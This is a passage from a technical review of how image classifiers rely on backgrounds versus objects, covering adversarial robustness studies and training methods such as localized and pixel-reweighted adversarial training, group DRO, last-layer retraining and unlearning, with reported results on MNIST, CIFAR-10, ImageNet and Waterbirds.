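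Networks trained on MNIST digits with rounded pixel values became much more robust without adversarial training and without losing accuracy on ordinary digits. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, credit this finding to Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. In *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019), rounding also raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 89.72% to 91.14% under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.3. Vaishnavi and colleagues report that the first layer of an adversarially trained MNIST network had learned to apply thresholds by itself.

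They interpret rounding as a way of separating the digit from the background, because it returns most background pixels to their original value. That is plausible, but rounding also repairs the white pixels inside the strokes, so its success doesn't show how much of the weakness came from the border. Rounding doesn't protect against changes larger than 0.5, such as a few pixels switched from black to white. It also creates a new kind of error, because someone can turn one digit into another with grey strokes that a person sees clearly but rounding erases, and the network will confidently classify the image as the original digit.

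Rounding does little for CIFAR-10, whose colours take many intermediate values. Vaishnavi and colleagues instead blacked out the backgrounds of MS-COCO photographs, in both training and testing, and let the attacker change only the object. Accuracy under attack rose from 2.28% to 3.01% for a normally trained network, so the background can't have been that network's main weakness. On traffic-sign photographs, where the object covered only about a quarter of the picture, accuracy rose from 18.69% to 38.38%. This larger gain might come from removing a background that made the network vulnerable, or from leaving the attacker fewer pixels to change.

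### Shared weights and pooling

The argument about always-black pixels holds only if each pixel has its own weight. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so the weights that process a black corner also process the digit in the middle, and training changes them. Melamed and colleagues don't cover convolutional networks in their theorems and leave that case to future work.

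A similar argument applies to patches. The gradient for a filter is a weighted sum of the patches it has processed, so if a pattern of pixels never occurs in any patch, the filter's response to that pattern stays at its random starting value. Smooth photographs rarely contain fine, irregular textures, so the filter's response to these may change little during training. But the same filter is applied everywhere, so this weakness would affect the object as much as the background. Later layers can also have weights that training never changes. This happens when a filter's output at a border position is zero for every training picture and the next layer has a separate weight for that position.

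Some indirect evidence suggests that photographs have empty dimensions too. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) suggested that adversarial examples lie outside the space of natural pictures, in regions where training hardly constrains the network. They perturbed ImageNet pictures by 1/255 per value, which cut a convolutional network's average confidence in its original answer from about 0.6 to below 0.15. Saving the altered pictures as JPEG files, which moves them closer to ordinary photographs, raised it to just over 0.4. Making changes of the same sizes as JPEG's, but randomly rearranged, didn't restore confidence. Compression made almost no difference to perturbations of 5/255 and 10/255, and the researchers say they don't understand why it works on small ones.

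Untrained convolutional networks are also sensitive to small changes in a picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that changing the picture by one gradient step usually changes the answer of a network with random weights. The step's length is around $1/\sqrt d$ of the picture's length, times a constant that depends on the network's design, where $d$ is the number of values in the picture. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 1/388. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, widths that don't grow much from one layer to the next, and smooth activation functions. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) requires only that the first layer be random and independent of the rest. Neither result describes a trained network or concerns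 the background in particular.

Sharing weights creates a different weakness at the border. A filter that has learned to detect fur in the middle of the image also detects it in a corner. Many networks average each filter's output over all positions, a step called global average pooling, so fur in the corner counts as much as fur on the animal. This could explain why Karmon and colleagues' corner patches were so effective, since they often contained fur or eyes. Smaller starting weights wouldn't help, because the attack uses weights the network has learned.

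Pooling also makes a predictive background more influential. Suppose the final layer averages over 49 positions, and a cow filter outputs 1 at the 12 positions that show the cow, while a grass filter outputs 1 at the other 37. The averages are 0.24 and 0.76, so the grass cue is about three times as large as the cow cue only because grass covers more of the picture. If grass always accompanies cows, the weight vector with the smallest norm has weights in the same ratio, and the grass supplies about 90% of the margin. In vision transformers, every patch can also contribute through attention.

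Most proofs about predictive backgrounds concern linear models or networks with one hidden layer, but the experiments include convolutional networks. Shah and colleagues found the preference for simple cues in four convolutional networks, and Sagawa and colleagues found the effect of network size in a ResNet10. Lim and colleagues split the output of a small convolutional network trained on Waterbirds into components. Heat maps for the components the network learned fastest were brightest on the background.

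### Telling the two causes apart

A small background radius is compatible with either cause, but other tests should give different results:

| Test | Predictive background | Leftover random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Show the background without the object | Accuracy above chance | Accuracy at chance |
| Retrain with backgrounds shuffled between classes | Sensitivity falls | Sensitivity stays |
| Retrain with smaller starting weights | Little change | Sensitivity falls |
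| Compare first-layer weights before and after training | Background weights have changed | Background weights are the same |
| Try the perturbation on a network trained from another random start | Often works | Rarely works |

Comparing the weights is the most direct test, but it works only in networks with a separate weight for each pixel. Melamed and colleagues build the perturbation from the network's starting weights. Another random start would give a nearly perpendicular direction, so the perturbation should not transfer to other networks. Perturbations of a learned cue should transfer. On artificial data, Shah and colleagues found that three different types of network had essentially the same weakness because all had learned the same simple cue.

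Shared filters complicate these tests. A network that responds to fur anywhere in the picture will stay sensitive to the background even after someone shuffles the backgrounds or reduces the starting weights, and a perturbation that exploits this sensitivity may well work on other networks. Such a perturbation should look like part of an object, whereas one that exploits leftover random weights should look like noise.

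Xiao and colleagues trained networks on backgrounds alone and showed that ImageNet backgrounds are predictive of the label. Random weights may still help explain why the tiniest perturbations work. Most of the tiny perturbations that Crawford and colleagues found for whole pictures barely affected other networks, though perturbations can fail to transfer for other reasons.

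## Which kinds of training move reliance from the background to the object?

Adversarial training is the usual defence against adversarial perturbations. Each step perturbs the training pictures to raise the current network's loss as much as possible within a set limit on the size of the change, then trains the network to label the perturbed pictures correctly. This increases the whole-image radius. Since no region radius is smaller than the whole-image radius, it also protects the network against small changes to the background. However, experiments with larger changes to the picture suggest that adversarially trained networks often depend more on what the background contains than ordinary networks do.

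### Noise on the object or on the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, built the RIVAL10 dataset to compare how much classifiers rely on the object and on the background. It has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as bird, ship and truck. Paid workers outlined the object in every picture, along with any of 18 attributes it had, such as a beak or wheels. The researchers took pretrained networks and trained only a new last layer on each for the ten classes. Every network then classified more than 90% of the test pictures correctly.

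They added random noise to either the object or the background, at seven strengths, with standard deviations from 30/255 to 210/255. If $a_{fg}$ is a network's accuracy with noise on the object and $a_{bg}$ its accuracy with noise on the background, its relative foreground sensitivity is

$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{a_{fg}+a_{bg}}{2}$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a network with that average accuracy, so the score runs from −1 to 1. A network that scores 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. One that scores 85% and 95% has an RFS of 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. The second network has a higher RFS despite its smaller gap because it makes fewer errors, and a larger share of them comes from noise on the object.

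Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) of any group, far below ordinary ResNets, and the size of the perturbations allowed in training made little difference. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers turned the whole background grey. Equal noise per pixel puts more total noise on a large background, but the results were similar when both regions received noise with the same L2 norm.

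This noise is random and much stronger than a typical adversarial perturbation. It destroys part of a region's content, so RFS is closer to a measure of necessity than to a comparison of region radii. A network can therefore have a large background radius but a low RFS.

### Why robustness can favour a spurious cue

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain the result with a linear model that predicts a number $Y$ from several normally distributed inputs. The core inputs determine $Y$, apart from some noise. The spurious inputs correlate with the core inputs but add no information about $Y$ once the core inputs are known. With unlimited data, ordinary training puts no weight on the spurious inputs.

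An attacker who may change the inputs by up to $\varepsilon$ in the $p$-norm can shift the prediction by up to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $\theta$ lists the weights and $1/p+1/q=1$, as in the formula for region radii. The attacker always shifts it away from $Y$, so an error of size $|e|$ becomes $|e|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$. Squaring this and averaging over the data gives the loss that adversarial training minimises:

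$$L(\theta)=\sigma^2+2c\,\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\,\sigma+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_q^2,\qquad c=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$$

Here $\sigma$ is the root-mean-square error without an attack. The loss now increases with the size of the weights as well as the size of the errors, and a spurious cue can help keep the weights small.

Suppose the object cue equals $Y$ and the background cue equals $s$ times $Y$. Many pairs of weights then predict $Y$ equally well, and the attacker does the least damage to the pair with the smallest $q$-norm. The table shows how much of this pair's squared weight is on the background.

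| Scale of the background cue, $s$ | L1 attacker | L2 attacker | L-infinity attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | any share |
| 3 | 50% | 90% | 100% |

If a classifier uses both cues, an L1 or L2 attacker has to divide the budget between them. An L-infinity attacker can change both cues by the full amount, so the classifier gains nothing by dividing its weight. The best defence against this attacker is to use whichever cue has the larger scale, because the same change is a smaller fraction of it. The preference for using both cues under L2 is what led to reliance on grass in the two-number example.

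Real backgrounds don't match the object perfectly, so using them lowers accuracy somewhat on unperturbed data. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi minimised the loss numerically for two core and three spurious inputs. Under L1 and L2, the share of squared weight on the spurious inputs rose with the attacker's budget. Under L-infinity, it rose only when they multiplied the spurious inputs by a large enough factor. When they disrupted the correlation between the two kinds of input, performance fell more for models that used all the inputs than for models restricted to the core ones. Their theorem gives only the form of the loss, and their other conclusions rest on these calculations and the argument about the attacker's budget. They therefore explain how adversarial training can increase reliance on a spurious cue, but don't prove that it always does.

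### Tests on twenty robust networks

They also tested 20 ResNets of two sizes, adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 or L-infinity attacks at five budgets each. They measured the background gap on ImageNet-9 and ran a second test on Waterbirds, a set of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes from a different collection. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds are on a matching background (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land), but in the test set only half are. They trained a new last layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds and measured how much accuracy fell when the background didn't match.

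| Networks with a larger drop than ordinary ones | L2 training | L-infinity training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The L2 results fit the theory well. For L-infinity, five or six out of ten is about what one would see if the training had no effect on backgrounds. The same difference appeared in a noise test on Salient ImageNet, which marks core regions for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Only L2 training lowered relative sensitivity to the core regions there, whereas both kinds of training lowered it on RIVAL10. The researchers conjecture that the backgrounds of ten very different classes differ on a large scale, while with 1,000 classes a small change can make one class's background resemble another's.

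Lower accuracy may explain some of the larger background gaps in adversarially trained networks. These networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures, and among the ordinary networks that Xiao and colleagues tested on ImageNet-9, the less accurate ones tended to have larger gaps. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi partly allow for this by dividing the gap by accuracy on same-class backgrounds. By that measure, the gap was 18.9% for a ResNet50 adversarially trained with a large L2 budget and 9.7% for an ordinary one. An ordinary network with equally low accuracy would be a better comparison.

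They also found that blur, noise and similar corruptions lowered the accuracy of robust and ordinary networks in roughly the same proportion. Robust networks lost proportionally more on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unexpected places. ObjectNet also varies the objects' orientation and the camera's viewpoint, so the extra loss may not come from the backgrounds.

In a final experiment, a spurious cue made networks more robust. The researchers gave most CIFAR-10 pictures from five of the classes a slight red tint and most from the other five a slight green one. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the more accurate the trained networks were under attack, as long as the test pictures were tinted too. A tint covers the whole picture, so an attacker has to change many pixels to reverse it.

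### Gradients that look like the object

The gradients of adversarially trained networks seem to contradict these findings. An ordinary network's gradient usually looks like noise to a person, but an adversarially trained network's gradient tends to follow recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a bird. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi mention this as a benefit of adversarial training, but it does not necessarily mean that the network is using the bird.

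Both findings can hold because a gradient's appearance depends on how the weights are arranged within a region, while reliance depends on the region's total contribution. Adversarial training penalises large numbers of small, irregular weights, since an attacker can exploit all of them at once. This probably leaves weights on coherent patterns, but background features such as a branch or a shoreline are as coherent as a wing. In the linear classifier with weight norms of 3 on the object and 4 on the background, rearranging the object's weights to trace its outline would make the gradient look much better without changing either norm.

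Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, used the gradients of an adversarially trained DenseNet121 to mark the important parts of bird photographs. The marked areas included things outside the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder, which often appears with hummingbirds. On RIVAL10, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps overlapped the object about equally well for all kinds of network, even though the networks' RFS scores differed widely.

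### Different budgets for different regions

Like ensembles and input dropout, ordinary adversarial training treats object and background alike. A program can instead attack them with different budgets, $\varepsilon_O$ for the object and $\varepsilon_B$ for the background. In the linear model, an L-infinity attacker can then shift the prediction by

$$\varepsilon_O\sum_{i\in O}|\theta_i|+\varepsilon_B\sum_{i\in B}|\theta_i|$$

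Each unit of weight adds a penalty equal to the attack budget of the region it falls on. To make the penalty for relying on the object smaller than the penalty for relying on the background, training should attack the background more strongly.

Rothberg and colleagues take this to the extreme by setting the object's budget to zero. Localized adversarial training runs projected gradient descent on each training picture, undoes any change to the protected pixels and trains the network on the result. They protected the middle of the picture instead of outlining each object, so the method needed no masks. The table gives the average loss of networks trained in three ways. For comparison, a network that gave all ten classes equal confidence would have a loss of 2.3.

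| Dataset and training | Ordinary pictures | Attack on all pixels | Attack on outer pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 0.041 | 68.19 | 61.80 |
| MNIST, all pixels attacked | 0.058 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| MNIST, outer pixels attacked | 0.040 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.214 | 54.00 | 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10, all pixels attacked | 0.405 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, outer pixels attacked | 0.211 | 45.37 | 0.23 |

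Localized training protected the outer pixels in both datasets without raising the loss on ordinary pictures. The loss fell slightly, by 4% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10, but each figure comes from one network and could be chance.

On MNIST, it also protected well against attacks on the whole image. Most of that network's weakness seems to have been in the outer pixels, as one would expect if training had left random weights there. On CIFAR-10, the loss under a whole-image attack fell only from 54.00 to 45.37, so the network was still confidently wrong. An attacker could still perturb the middle. Standard adversarial training did much better against this attack, but its loss was still no lower than it would be if the network gave every class equal probability, and it nearly doubled the loss on ordinary images.

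These results show that the CIFAR-10 network became less sensitive to changes in the outer pixels. It is less clear whether the network came to rely more on the object, because Rothberg and colleagues didn't replace any backgrounds or remove any objects.

Pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART) varies the budget in the other direction. In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) first gave one quarter of each CIFAR-10 picture a budget of 6/255 and the rest 12/255. Moving the smaller budget from the bottom right to the top left raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 76.8% to 78.0% and accuracy under attack from 46.8% to 47.7%.

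PART uses Grad-CAM to choose where to lower the budget, so it needs no human masks. After 20 rounds of ordinary adversarial training, it keeps the full budget of 8/255 for pixels that Grad-CAM ranks as important and lowers it to 7/255 for the others. On CIFAR-10, this raised ordinary accuracy from 82.6% to 83.4% and left accuracy under a strong combination of attacks almost unchanged, at 41.7%. On photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.1% with no loss of robustness.

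Zhang, Liu and colleagues say that PART guides networks towards meaningful parts of an image, such as a horse, and show heat maps as evidence. The linear model gives a reason to doubt this: if Grad-CAM marks the horse as important, PART penalises weight on the background 7/8 as much as weight on the horse, which slightly favours the background. If the network already relies on grass, Grad-CAM may mark the grass as important, because nothing in the method identifies the object.

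Redgrave and Czajka call their method the opposite of PART because it doesn't perturb the important pixels. They compared two versions of it with other methods on photographs of 200 bird species, letting the attacker change any pixel at test time. In one version, people mark the important pixels by outlining the bird. In the other, a program selects the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for half of the gradient's total size. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet50.

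| Training | No attack | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard adversarial | 34.6 | 22.2 | 4.6 |
| PART | 46.7 | 30.1 | 4.2 |
| Bird left unperturbed, human outlines | 52.3 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| Important pixels left unperturbed, automatic | 57.2 | 31.7 | 1.6 |
| Friendly adversarial | 53.2 | 35.3 | 5.6 |

Protecting the bird during training did better than standard adversarial training in every column. Friendly adversarial training also did better than standard training in every column, and slightly better than protecting the bird. It treats all regions alike and uses the mildest perturbations that still fool the network. The gain may therefore come mainly from using a weaker attack during training, regardless of where the perturbations fall. Protecting important pixels can also greatly reduce robustness. For a larger network on CIFAR-10,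 it raised ordinary accuracy from 83.9% to 86.1% but lowered accuracy under the strongest attack from 45.5% to 36.5%. Redgrave and Czajka didn't test how much any of these networks relied on the background.

### Subtracting the background's score

Some versions of adversarial training also perturb pictures to make the network more confident in the correct class, then train it to give an attacked picture the same scores as this helped version. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment*, found that networks trained this way respond more strongly to the background when given helped pictures. If so, training the network to match those scores rewards it for using the background.

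Their method corrects the target:

1. Perturb the picture to raise confidence in the correct class, and record the scores.
2. Black out the pixels that Grad-CAM ranks highly in the original picture, and record the scores for what remains.
3. Subtract the second set of scores from the first.
4. Train the network so that its output for the attacked picture matches the result.

Suppose the helped picture scores 8 for "cow" and 3 for "horse", and the background alone scores 4 and 1. Subtracting the background's scores gives a new target of 4 and 2. The margin falls from 5 to 2 because the background contributed 3 points of it. Another term in the loss makes the whole picture's scores less similar to the background's.

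Adding the correction to this kind of training raised accuracy on ImageNet from 62.6% to 65.9% on ordinary pictures and from 40.2% to 41.7% under a strong combination of attacks. On CIFAR-10, both figures rose by about one percentage point. The method doesn't require masks.

However, this method treats the pixels that Grad-CAM ranks low as the background. If the network relies heavily on grass, the grass could rank high, and would then count as part of the object and stay in the target. Zhang, Weng and colleagues note that a segmentation program could supply the regions instead, which would avoid this problem. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* that suppressing the background everywhere loses information, because the background is sometimes useful evidence. They train an extra component to estimate when it helps.

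### New backgrounds

All these methods leave the correlation between backgrounds and labels in place. Xiao and colleagues removed it by training on ImageNet-9 objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Compared with training on the original photographs, this raised accuracy by 17.3 points on test images of the same kind, but lowered it somewhat on ordinary photographs, where the background is a useful clue. The method needs an outline of every training object, though a program can draw the outlines from bounding boxes.

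Some of the 17.3 points may come from something other than ignoring the background. Pasting lowers accuracy even when the new background matches the class, and training on any pasted pictures would probably have recovered some of that loss.

### Reweighting groups

If the training set already contains some exceptions, such as waterbirds on land, training can give them more weight. The Waterbirds dataset has four groups, one for each combination of bird and background. Suppose the average loss is 0.1 on matching pictures and 2.0 on exceptions. If 5% of the pictures are exceptions, the overall average is only 0.195, so the network appears to be doing well. Giving matching pictures and exceptions equal weight raises the average to 1.05.

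Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues, goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \bigl(\text{average loss on group } g\bigr)$$

The program raises a group's weight when its loss is high and lowers it as the loss falls. This requires background and bird labels for every training picture, but no masks.

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* compares Group DRO with ordinary training on Waterbirds, starting from a CLIP ResNet50 model. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 54.4% to 73.7% but lowered average accuracy from 93.5% to 83.3%. Like the extra weights in the two-number example, it can stop helping once a network has memorised the exceptions. It also cannot help if the training data has no exceptions to reweight.

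### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to detect the object, but its last layer may give the object detectors too little weight. In that case, we can shift its reliance to the object by training only a new last layer on pictures in which the background doesn't predict the label. In the two-number example, this would change the weights from (0.2, 0.4) to (1, 0) without changing how the network measures either cue.

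*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* tests two ways of retraining the last layer of a CLIP vision transformer on Waterbirds. A new last layer trained in the ordinary way, on the usual set where 95% of backgrounds match the bird, had a worst-group accuracy of 61.6%. Deep feature reweighting, which trains the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from all four combinations of bird and background, reached 91.3%, but it needs background labels for those pictures. Automatic feature reweighting, which gives more weight to pictures that an earlier classifier handled badly, reached 89.1%. It doesn't need background labels to set the weights, but it still needs some pictures whose backgrounds don't match the bird.

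Average accuracy also rose, from 79.8% to 93.4% and 91.5%. The test set is balanced, so half of its birds are on the wrong background. Relying less on the background could instead lower accuracy on photographs taken in ordinary habitats, where most backgrounds match the bird.

Retraining the last layer worked much better here than Group DRO did in the other comparison, but the two comparisons used different networks, so the figures don't show which method is better. Retraining the last layer also can't create an object detector if the rest of the network lacks one.

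### Representations that ignore the background

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* also introduces a method for training sets that contain no exceptions. CLIP and SigLIP 2 each turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the method relies on the list for an object on a background being close to the sum of the lists for the two shown separately. For one transformer design, the cosine between the list for the combined picture and the sum averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, compared with between 0.66 and 0.75 for models of the same design trained without captions.

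The first stage pastes an object onto $K$ random backgrounds and averages the lists. If $v_{obj}$ is the object's part and $v_k$ the part from background $k$, the average is roughly

$$v_{obj}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K v_k$$

As $K$ grows, the second term approaches the average for all backgrounds, which is the same for every object and so contains no information about the class. The second stage pastes the object onto more backgrounds and trains the model to represent every version by that average list. After that, the model's weights stay fixed, and only a new last layer is trained on the actual task.

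The table shows percentage accuracy on Waterbirds when the last layer is trained only on images whose background matches the bird. The control used the same pasted pictures as the new method, but learned from their class labels instead of the averaged lists.

| Model before the last layer | CLIP, average | CLIP, worst group | SigLIP 2, average | SigLIP 2, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4 | 24.5 | 63.2 | 21.9 |
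| Control | 86.7 | 71.4 | 88.9 | 76.8 |
| New method | 94.2 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 92.7 |

When the last layer's training set has no exceptions, the new method does nearly as well as it does with 5% exceptions. But the model had already seen thousands of birds on random backgrounds in the earlier stages, and the bird photographs came from the same collection that Waterbirds uses. Based on the control, this exposure accounts for about 47 of the 67 points that CLIP gained in the worst group.

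A high score on Waterbirds also doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. The researchers tested a variant of the method that replaced the averaged lists with two random ones, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. This variant still reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but only 11.7% and 7.1% on two pairs of birds from CounterAnimal's real photographs. The full method raised worst-group accuracy on both pairs by more than 10 points over the original models. It also raised worst-group accuracy by 30 points for telling cars from trucks in another set of photographs, although the pasted pictures for that test had included no trucks.

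The method needs only a small number of outlines. With 50 outlined birds, each pasted onto at least 16 backgrounds, CLIP came within three points of the result it reached with about 5,000. Rough outlines worked nearly as well as exact ones. Bounding boxes, which include some of the original background, lowered worst-group accuracy from 91.6% to 82.5%.

The main drawback is that the model largely loses the ability to recognise scenes. After the bird training, CLIP's accuracy fell from 81% to 1% on pictures of oceans and from 93% to 0% on classrooms. On igloos, which are more like objects, it fell only from 93% to 81%. The benefit is also easy to undo. Worst-group accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers went on to train the whole model, rather than just the last layer, on Waterbirds with matching backgrounds.

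### Unlearning what the scene suggests

*Partition-Aware Unlearning* tries to make trained multimodal language models stop reporting objects that only the scene suggests. Its most successful version sorts pictures by whether they contain a target object, such as a bench, and whether they contain things that often appear with it. Pictures of the object without its usual surroundings form the "retain" set, and pictures of the surroundings without the object form the "forget" set. Further training then minimises

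$$L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda\,L_{\text{forget}},\qquad L_{\text{forget}}=\frac2\beta\log\Bigl(1+\Bigl(\frac{p}{p_0}\Bigr)^{\beta}\Bigr)$$

The first term keeps the model answering "yes" when the object is present. In the second, $p$ is the probability that the model answers "yes" to a picture without the object, and $p_0$ is its value before unlearning. The constants $\lambda$ and $\beta$ control how strongly the model forgets. With $\beta=1$, the pressure to lower $\log p$ falls to about 18% of its starting value once $p$ is a tenth of $p_0$. This reduces the risk that training will continue to lower $p$ after the association has gone and damage other abilities.

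When pictures showed an object's usual surroundings without the object, the original model reported the object 56% to 65% of the time, depending on how the researchers made the pictures. After unlearning with the three versions of the method, the model did so 12% to 23% of the time. On 4,000 questions about whether an object was present, unlearning corrected 940 of LLaVA's wrong answers and made only 12 correct ones wrong.

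The benefit on Waterbirds was more modest. Unlearning gave the ResNet50 version of CLIP a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% and an average accuracy of 90.9%. Fine-tuning the same model on data derived from Waterbirds, without unlearning, gave 77.1% and 81.3%, respectively. Unlearning therefore added 2.5 points in the worst group, but its larger advantage was avoiding the loss in average accuracy.

This version needs labels for whether each picture contains the object, but it doesn't need object outlines. A language model proposes things that might appear with the object, and a detection program searches the pictures for them. If the language model doesn't propose a cue, such as the source tags on the horse photographs, the method can't select pictures that would train the network to stop relying on it.
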